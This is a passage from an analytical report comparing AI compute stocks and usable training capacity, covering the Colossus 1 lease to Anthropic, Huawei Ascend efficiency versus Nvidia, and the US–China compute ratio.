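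Mujtaba's article also compared xAI's 11% with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. It presented the Meta and Google figures as fleet-wide but gave no source for either. Each matches a published figure for a single training run, Meta's Llama 3 405B during its phase on 8,192 H100s and Google's PaLM from 2022. Those H100s were about 1% of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2024. If the figures came from those runs, the article compared two companies' best results on dense models with a figure that may cover everything xAI was training, and we can't infer anything from it about the average chip at Meta or Google.

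### What became of Colossus 1

A month after the memo, on 6 May, Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site. Anthropic confirmed that the deal gave it more than 300 megawatts. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* puts the site at more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. According to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic also has access to part of Colossus 2, the payments run until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

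SpaceX, Elon Musk and the press gave different reasons for the lease. In its prospectus, SpaceX called the lease a way to make money from "unused compute capacity". Musk wrote that he was willing to lease the site because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that the site's ageing network and mixture of Nvidia generations made things worse.

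These explanations can all be true. A company with a newer site full of identical chips would naturally train there and rent out its older site with mixed chips. The explanations suggest that an H100-equivalent in Colossus 1 was less useful to SpaceX for training than one in Colossus 2, even though both count equally in a chip total.

Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 mainly for inference. About 280,000 H100e therefore moved from SpaceX to Anthropic, and largely from training to serving users, but a table of owners still lists every chip under SpaceX. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's total in mid-2026 at 1.4 million H100e, which leaves about 1.1 million for SpaceX's own lab without Colossus 1. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October, probably another 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month. Reflection, the company that trained Beam, has a smaller contract. SpaceX is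 also still building Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

With 90-day notice periods, the users of chips can change much faster than the owners. An owner can take back rented chips for its own training within a few months, so a developer that rents can lose capacity it was counting on.

### Idle chips outside the leading labs

Companies that merely use AI seem to leave far more of their chips idle. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey, 81% of organizations running AI in production said the GPUs they use are idle at least half the time. The August figure was 80%.

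The survey had only 102 respondents, some of them consultants, and the question about idle chips went to a subset. Sampling error alone is therefore at least 8 percentage points either way. The answers are also opinions about something that many of these companies may not measure. Only 22% said they rigorously track the return on their AI spending, and 27% of those who answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models are open-weight. The survey also counts every organization equally, regardless of how many GPUs it has. Five technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, so even an accurate result could describe only a small part of the installed stock.

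Reports of idle chips in China involve larger sites. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the AI data centres built there in 2023 and 2024 stood largely unused. It cited a claim by two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian and 36Kr, that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were idle. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built many of these centres to rent out for pretraining, often in remote regions with cheap power. Demand then moved towards inference, which customers prefer to run close to their users. In July 2025 Reuters reported that officials were planning a network to sell the surplus computing power.

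The 80% is an upper figure that MIT Technology Review reported second-hand, and it covers only new facilities. It does not apply to all the chips in China, where the large technology companies were short of advanced chips during the same period. A developer also could not easily use the surplus for one big training run, because the data centres are scattered across provinces, with different chips and no dedicated fibre between them. They are better suited to many small jobs. An inventory based on chip sales still counts each of those chips at its full peak performance.

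## Do equal compute stocks give equal training capacity?

Two owners with the same H100-equivalent (H100e) total can differ at every step between the installed chips and the computation that trains a model, and these differences can add up. Suppose each owner has 500,000 H100e, which gives both fleets a BF16 peak of 4.95 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. One has about 198,000 GB300s on a single campus. The other has about 658,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, spread over many sites with no dedicated fibre between them.

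The owners are invented and the inputs are illustrative, but nearly all of them come from figures that companies or analysts have published.

| Input | GB300 campus: low, middle, high | Scattered 910Cs: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Share running | 72% in all cases | 72% in all cases |
| Share assigned to training | 50% in all cases | 50% in all cases |
| Goodput | 77%, 90%, 92% | 40%, 60%, 75% |
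| MFU against the BF16 peak | 19%, 27%, 34% | 18%, 30%, 34% |
| Largest site, running H100e | 360,000 | 36,000, 81,000, 141,000 |

The 72% assumes a one-quarter installation delay and a stock growing as fast as Google's did in 2025, and the 50% is OpenAI's estimated split for that year. The campus's goodput values come from *Beam Model Technical Report* and Meta's Llama 3 run. Its MFU values are the speeds of three runs on Blackwell chips, divided by the GB300's 2,500 TFLOP/s. The low value uses Beam's 473 TFLOP/s, the middle value uses the 673 that Nvidia measured on 2,048 GB200s, and the high value uses the 858 that Tao and colleagues measured on 512 chips. The 673 comes from *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes Nvidia's models for robots and other physical systems.

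For the Ascend owner, the MFU values come from three runs on Huawei hardware, described below. The goodput range is the one Cunningham assumed when he modelled a large Chinese run, and his base case implies a goodput of 60%. The site sizes are the low, middle and high estimates for a real Huawei data centre.

| Usable training capacity, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 campus | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
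| Scattered 910Cs, all sites together | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Scattered 910Cs, largest site only | 0.26 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

In the middle case, the campus owner uses about 9% of its BF16 peak for training and the scattered owner about 6%. The campus owner does only 1.35 times as much training arithmetic in total. On a single large run it does three times as much, even though the scattered owner devotes its whole largest site to the run and the campus owner keeps half of its chips for other work. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 134 days on the campus and about 13 months at the scattered owner's largest Ascend site. Training across all the Ascend sites at full efficiency would take about six months.

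The low column combines several unfavourable inputs and the high column several favourable ones, so neither is a likely outcome. The ranges also overlap, since a campus owner with low values (2.6) would do less training than a scattered owner with high ones (4.5). Published data therefore support a clear difference in the largest training run, but a much weaker one in total capacity.

Whether the scattered owner can combine its sites depends on the network. *Poseidon* (2026) describes software for pretraining across separate Ascend clusters of different generations, with bandwidth of 1,400 gigabits per second inside a server, 200 between servers and 75 between clusters. One test spread a 70-billion-parameter model over 288 chips. This is far fewer than 658,000, so the example treats the sites as separate.

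### Counting the same loss twice

Some published figures for weak chips already include losses that the accounting identity subtracts again. The 910C is rated at 0.76 H100e based on its data sheet and about 0.60 based on measured speeds. At 752 TFLOP/s and 30% MFU, it does 226 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. An analyst who applies the same 30% to the 0.60 weight gets 178 TFLOP/s, which is 21% too low because the measured weight already accounts for the chip running below its peak.

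The error is larger with Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Ascends per GB300 in delivered training, which gives a weight of roughly 0.28. Applying a 30% MFU and a 60% goodput to that weight would give about 50 TFLOP/s per chip. Applying them to the data-sheet figure gives 135 TFLOP/s, or 2.7 times as much.

The calculation is consistent if it pairs the data-sheet weight with the weak chip's own MFU, or the measured weight with the reference chip's MFU. With Meta's 40% MFU on the H100, the second method gives 0.60 × 989 × 40%, or 237 TFLOP/s, within 5% of the first. Some of that agreement is luck, because the 60% weight came from inference.

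It is also unclear which H100 figure the 60% refers to. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, apply it to the H100's data-sheet peak and get about 593 TFLOP/s, or 80% of the 910C's ceiling. But they also note that an H100 reaches only 700–750 TFLOP/s on large matrix multiplications. Sixty percent of that would be 420–450 TFLOP/s, or less than 60% of the 910C's ceiling. An analyst who picks the wrong baseline is off by about a third before any double counting.

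Goodput and MFU can also count the same losses. Cunningham's 40–75% goodput range includes losses from failures, restarts and communication delays, but waiting for communication already lowers the 30% MFU he multiplies it by. Removing this overlap would raise the scattered owner's capacity considerably. If its goodput were 90%, like the campus owner's, its middle result would rise from 3.2 to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and pass the campus's 4.3. The campus owner's lead in total capacity therefore depends on the assumed difference in goodput, and nobody has published goodput for a large Ascend run.

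Satellite estimates of a site count only chips that are already operating, so multiplying them by the share running would subtract the installation delay twice. The results above for the largest Ascend site therefore leave that factor out.

### Losses that every owner shares

Most of the losses between a data-sheet total and a trained model affect everyone. Nvidia's chips can't hold their top clock speed under load for any customer, and every large cluster loses time to crashes. Such losses make the totals too high without changing anyone's share:

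Share of usable capacity = (own stock × own efficiency) ÷ (sum over all owners of stock × efficiency)

Efficiency here means the product of all the fractions in the accounting identity. If every owner's efficiency is 9%, the 9% cancels, and each owner's share of usable capacity equals its share of installed stock. If efficiencies differ, the ratio of two owners' usable capacities is the ratio of their stocks times the ratio of their efficiencies. For example, an owner with nine times the stock and twice the efficiency of another has 18 times the usable capacity.

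Even the largest deductions, such as the one for an MFU of 20–40%, do not affect concentration unless one owner's deduction is much bigger than another's. This removes much of the case for correcting compute shares. Deductions could differ between owners because of chip type, software, cluster size and the speed of installation. They could also differ because of the split between training and serving users, although owners can change that split.

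Correcting for efficiency also changes a small share of compute proportionally more than a large one. If an actor with 10% of the stock is half as efficient as its only rival, its usable share falls to 5.3%, while the rival's rises only from 90% to 94.7%.

A loss common to all owners cancels out only when comparing their shares. A training run of a given size needs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the same loss can leave a small owner unable to finish it in a useful time.

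### The ratio between the United States and China

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute differ by nearly a factor of two. The cluster counts in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* imply 5 to 1, and the customs records that Epoch AI used imply about 7 to 1. Dan Wang also uses roughly 7 to 1 in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency. Parrack (2026) argues from a US advantage of 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

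An efficiency penalty for Huawei's chips should apply only to their share of China's compute stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total near 2 million H100e. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs, which each have half the 910C's peak performance. These total about 0.9 million H100e, and the figure was probably nearer 0.8 million at the end of 2025. Ascends therefore made up roughly two-fifths of China's stock at that time, and most of the rest came from Nvidia.

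| US–China ratio of installed stock | China's share of the two | Ascends at half efficiency | China's whole stock at half efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 13.8% | 9.1% |
| 7 to 1 | 12.5% | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 to 1 | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.3% |

Halving the usable compute credited to Ascend chips lowers China's usable total by a fifth. Uncertainty about the installed stock matters more, because China's share is two-fifths lower if the ratio of installed compute is 9:1 against it rather than 5:1.

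The Ascend portion is growing. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Levi Li, DIGITIMES, July 2026) reports that domestic chips had overtaken imports in China, though Nvidia still dominated frontier training. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A company that does this loses little training capacity to Huawei's software, so applying a training penalty to every Ascend in China is too harsh for these companies.

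### What Ascend training runs have achieved

Huawei and others who train on its chips have published several MFU figures:

| Run | Ascend hardware | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters, before tuning | about 4,000 chips | 18.9% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | about 6,000 chips | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro post-training, before tuning | one CloudMatrix 384 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro post-training, after tuning | one CloudMatrix 384 | 34.2% |
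| Mixture-of-experts model, 505 billion parameters | 384 910Cs | 19.1% |
| Dense 7-billion-parameter model, standard software | 64 910Cs | 35.7% |
| Dense 7-billion-parameter model, new software | 64 910Cs | 48.0% |

The Pangu figures come from *Pangu Ultra MoE* and the DeepSeek figures from *SLAI T-Rex*. The last three rows come from Sun and colleagues, who use a peak of about 706 TFLOP/s per 910C. With the usual peak of 752 TFLOP/s, the 19.1% would be 17.9%, which is the low value in the example.

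Large mixture-of-experts runs on Blackwell chips reached 19–38% of the BF16 peak, which largely overlaps with the range for Ascend chips. Utilization was also similar in small runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports 56% on H100s for training that took under 16,000 chip-hours, compared with 48% for the dense model on 910Cs. On this evidence, Ascend chips reach about the same share of their peak as Nvidia chips, or slightly less.

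The 910C is weaker than the GB300, but its arithmetic units are easier to keep busy because it has more memory bandwidth relative to its compute. Its memory delivers one byte for every 235 BF16 operations the chip can do, compared with one for every 313 on the GB300.

Sun and colleagues also recorded where the time went in their largest run. The chips spent 65.1% of each step computing, 31.4% waiting for communication and 3.5% idle. Traffic between experts took 19.5% and the optimizer's communication 7.8%. The run reached only 19.1% MFU, so the chips ran at about 29% of peak even while computing. This is partly because they recalculated intermediate results in 47 of the 51 layers to save memory, and MFU doesn't count that work. Counting it would raise the 29% to about 38%. The run was a short demonstration, measured over only 21 steps.

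Published MFU figures probably make Ascend look better than it is, because they exclude runs that never finish. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chip roadmap reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman mention historically poor utilization on large Huawei clusters, and in July 2025 they knew of no Huawei training run on more than several thousand Ascends.

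In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced a far larger run, saying it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and it was trained on over 35 trillion tokens. From these figures, Cunningham estimates that the run used about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Meituan said the chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were 910Bs or something similar. Cunningham estimates that the run took 33 days, assuming an MFU of 30%. Meituan has not disclosed the duration, utilization or failure rate, so LongCat shows that a run on 50,000 domestic chips can finish, but not how efficiently.

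Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten in delivered training is a much larger gap than these MFU figures imply. One of his own examples suggests that much of the estimated gap comes from assuming that the Nvidia cluster runs better than published ones have. He estimates that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically pretrain a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in around five days, and that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49. Five days implies about 1,100 TFLOP/s per GB300. Reflection got 473 in its Beam run, and the 512-chip benchmark reached 858 on a B300. At Beam's speed and goodput, the ratio would fall to a little over three, and at the benchmark's speed with 90% goodput it would be about seven.

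### Horinger and Colossus 2

The clearest site-level comparison comes from Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe how Epoch AI estimated its size from satellite images:

1. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has few cooling towers, so Epoch AI assumed that it holds no dense AI servers and left it out.
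2. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling. Their cooling capacity implies a combined 286 megawatts for computing equipment.
3. Blurred, coloured fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested that three of the buildings were running. The fourth was finished but had shown no sign of operating.
4. Epoch AI then filled the running buildings with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before each one opened.

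The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute, with a range of about 8 to 31 times across that interval.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to bring the site to 104,000 in late December 2026 and another building to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. The 141,000 projection is separate from the top of the current interval, which happens to be the same number. For the 2028 building, Epoch AI multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area.

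Cottier and Bye searched China's other main data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger held only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. Most Chinese compute therefore sits in smaller sites, like that of the scattered owner described above. Horinger also probably serves many customers, so its 81,000 H100e are not all available to one lab.

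### Huawei's output and the memory limit

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is even wider in new supply than in the existing stock. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips totaling 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia 5.9 million chips totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the extreme of the confidence intervals. McGuire estimated 4% for 2026, assuming Huawei makes 2 million Ascends, and 2% for 2027, even if it makes 4 million.

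These ratios compare two companies. The ratio between the United States and China is smaller because China also buys and smuggles Nvidia chips, so using 25 to 1 for the two countries would overstate the gap about threefold.

High-bandwidth memory is what limits Huawei for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year breaks down by memory source:

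- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, with slower memory in place of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, using stockpiled and smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

Half of the new chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed mainly for reading prompts. Each has only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, half as much as a 910C. Counting chips in H100 equivalents gives the 950PR the same weight as the 950DT, which has 4 TB/s. The lower bandwidth should not slow pretraining on large matrices much, but it would slow reinforcement learning.

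Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That share would be 11% if Huawei could smuggle ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, so Nvidia's lead in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, and chip performance should become the larger problem for Huawei. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

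Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia through 2030. They note that Huawei's updated roadmap aims for a sevenfold performance gain over two chip generations, partly through faster low-precision arithmetic.

### Can systems, power and software close the gap?

The case against a large Chinese penalty is that Huawei can make up for weak chips with bigger systems, plentiful electricity and better software, and there is some evidence for each.

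Huawei's scale-up domains are already larger than Nvidia's, and its next one will have up to 8,192 chips, each with 1 TB/s of link bandwidth. That is more than five times as much bandwidth per unit of FP8 arithmetic as Nvidia's GB300 has. But Epoch AI explains that the 1 TB/s figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network. Traffic between distant chips passes through several layers, any of which may be congested, while Nvidia guarantees that each of the 72 chips in its domain can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to determine how much this difference matters.

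The 505-billion-parameter run gives a rough upper limit on the gain from a better network. If all the waiting for communication disappeared, the run would go 1.46 times as fast, and its MFU would rise from 19% to 28%. Even then, a GB300 at the same MFU would do 3.3 times as much BF16 arithmetic as each chip in the run.

China's position is strongest in electricity. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts each, while a GB200 with its share of other equipment needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. At Horinger's rate, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, which China can supply. Newer chips also narrow the difference in energy use. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, and a third as much as a 910C. Cheap power therefore lets China run the chips it has but doesn't increase their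 number.

Software has produced the largest measured gains. Tuning raised MFU 1.6-fold for Pangu Ultra MoE and nearly threefold for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% gain for a smaller Huawei model. According to Epoch AI, these gains could continue because Chinese labs short of chips have a strong reason to find bottlenecks in Huawei's software, and each fix helps the next lab. The Ascend 950 also supports the programming model that Nvidia's software uses, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia chips. However, Epoch AI still puts Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. Some of the gains come from fixing poor initial performance, and Nvidia customers also tune their runs.

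The argument is fairly persuasive about efficiency, but even complete success would only remove the penalty. In the 9-to-1 case, where Ascends make up two-fifths of China's stock, raising them from half efficiency to parity would move China from 8.2% to 10% of the two countries' combined usable capacity. The remaining gap comes from the number and peak speed of chips.

Chinese labs can close some of the gap by spending more if they can buy foreign chips. IFP estimates that Blackwell clusters train 1.5 times as well as H200 clusters, and that Chinese labs with access to H200s could therefore match American training clusters at about 50% extra cost. This assumes access to Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't apply to a developer who can get only Ascends.

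### Pooling and lab access

Parrack considers a different objection, that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The comparison would then be between China and individual American companies, and a fully pooled China would have had about as much compute as one leading American lab at the end of 2025. China had roughly 2 million H100e, a little more than the 1.74 million available to OpenAI. Counting Ascends at half efficiency lowers China's total to about 1.6 million, almost the same as Google DeepMind's estimated 1.58 million.

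Pooling on that scale would take chips away from every other Chinese developer and from customers. The chips would also be hard to combine. Cunningham explains that processors from Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and others use different software, networks and number formats, so a lab can give each type its own jobs but can't easily run one synchronized training job across them. The biggest sites each hold about 4% of the national total. Pooled chips could handle experiments, evaluations and answer generation well enough, which would free the best clusters for the main run.

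Without pooling, each Chinese lab has much less compute for training than the national total suggests. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the 400,000 Ascends Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory do 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. At 18% of peak, as in the example's middle case, and with every chip training all year, they would do 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for between three and four runs the size of Grok 4's. Blablová and Rahman describe Chinese AI as split between dozens of developers, so the average developer would not have enough for one such run. DeepSeek reportedly has 16,000 Huawei chips, around 1% of all the Ascends sold, though it also has Nvidia chips.

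American compute is divided as well, but even the smallest of the five leading developers had about 640,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

### How many months is a twofold penalty worth?

Because compute grows quickly, an efficiency penalty works like a delay. An owner who gets half as much training from each H100e has the capacity today that an equally large, fully efficient owner had some months ago:

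Months of delay = 12 × ln(penalty) ÷ ln(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Penalty 1.25 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold, Nvidia's projected output, 2026–2028 | 4 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 2.6-fold, the world's installed compute | 3 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 4.1-fold, training compute of notable models | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |

At the recent growth rate of the world's compute stock, a twofold penalty cancels about nine months of growth, and the 1.25-fold penalty that applies to China's mixed stock cancels about three.

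The table assumes that the penalized owner's stock grows as fast as everyone else's, but China's may grow more slowly. If China had 3 million H100e and added 1 million a year, close to what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce by 2028 with Chinese memory, it would need three years to double its stock and offset a twofold penalty. Imports or smuggling would shorten that time.

A delay in compute does not produce an equal delay in models. By the same formula, a 7-to-1 stock ratio is a delay of about two years at 2.6-fold annual growth. Yet Wang, who uses that ratio, estimates that American models lead by six to nine months. Evidently, either Chinese developers make up much of the difference in other ways, or national totals are a poor guide to how much compute the best lab in each country can use for one model.
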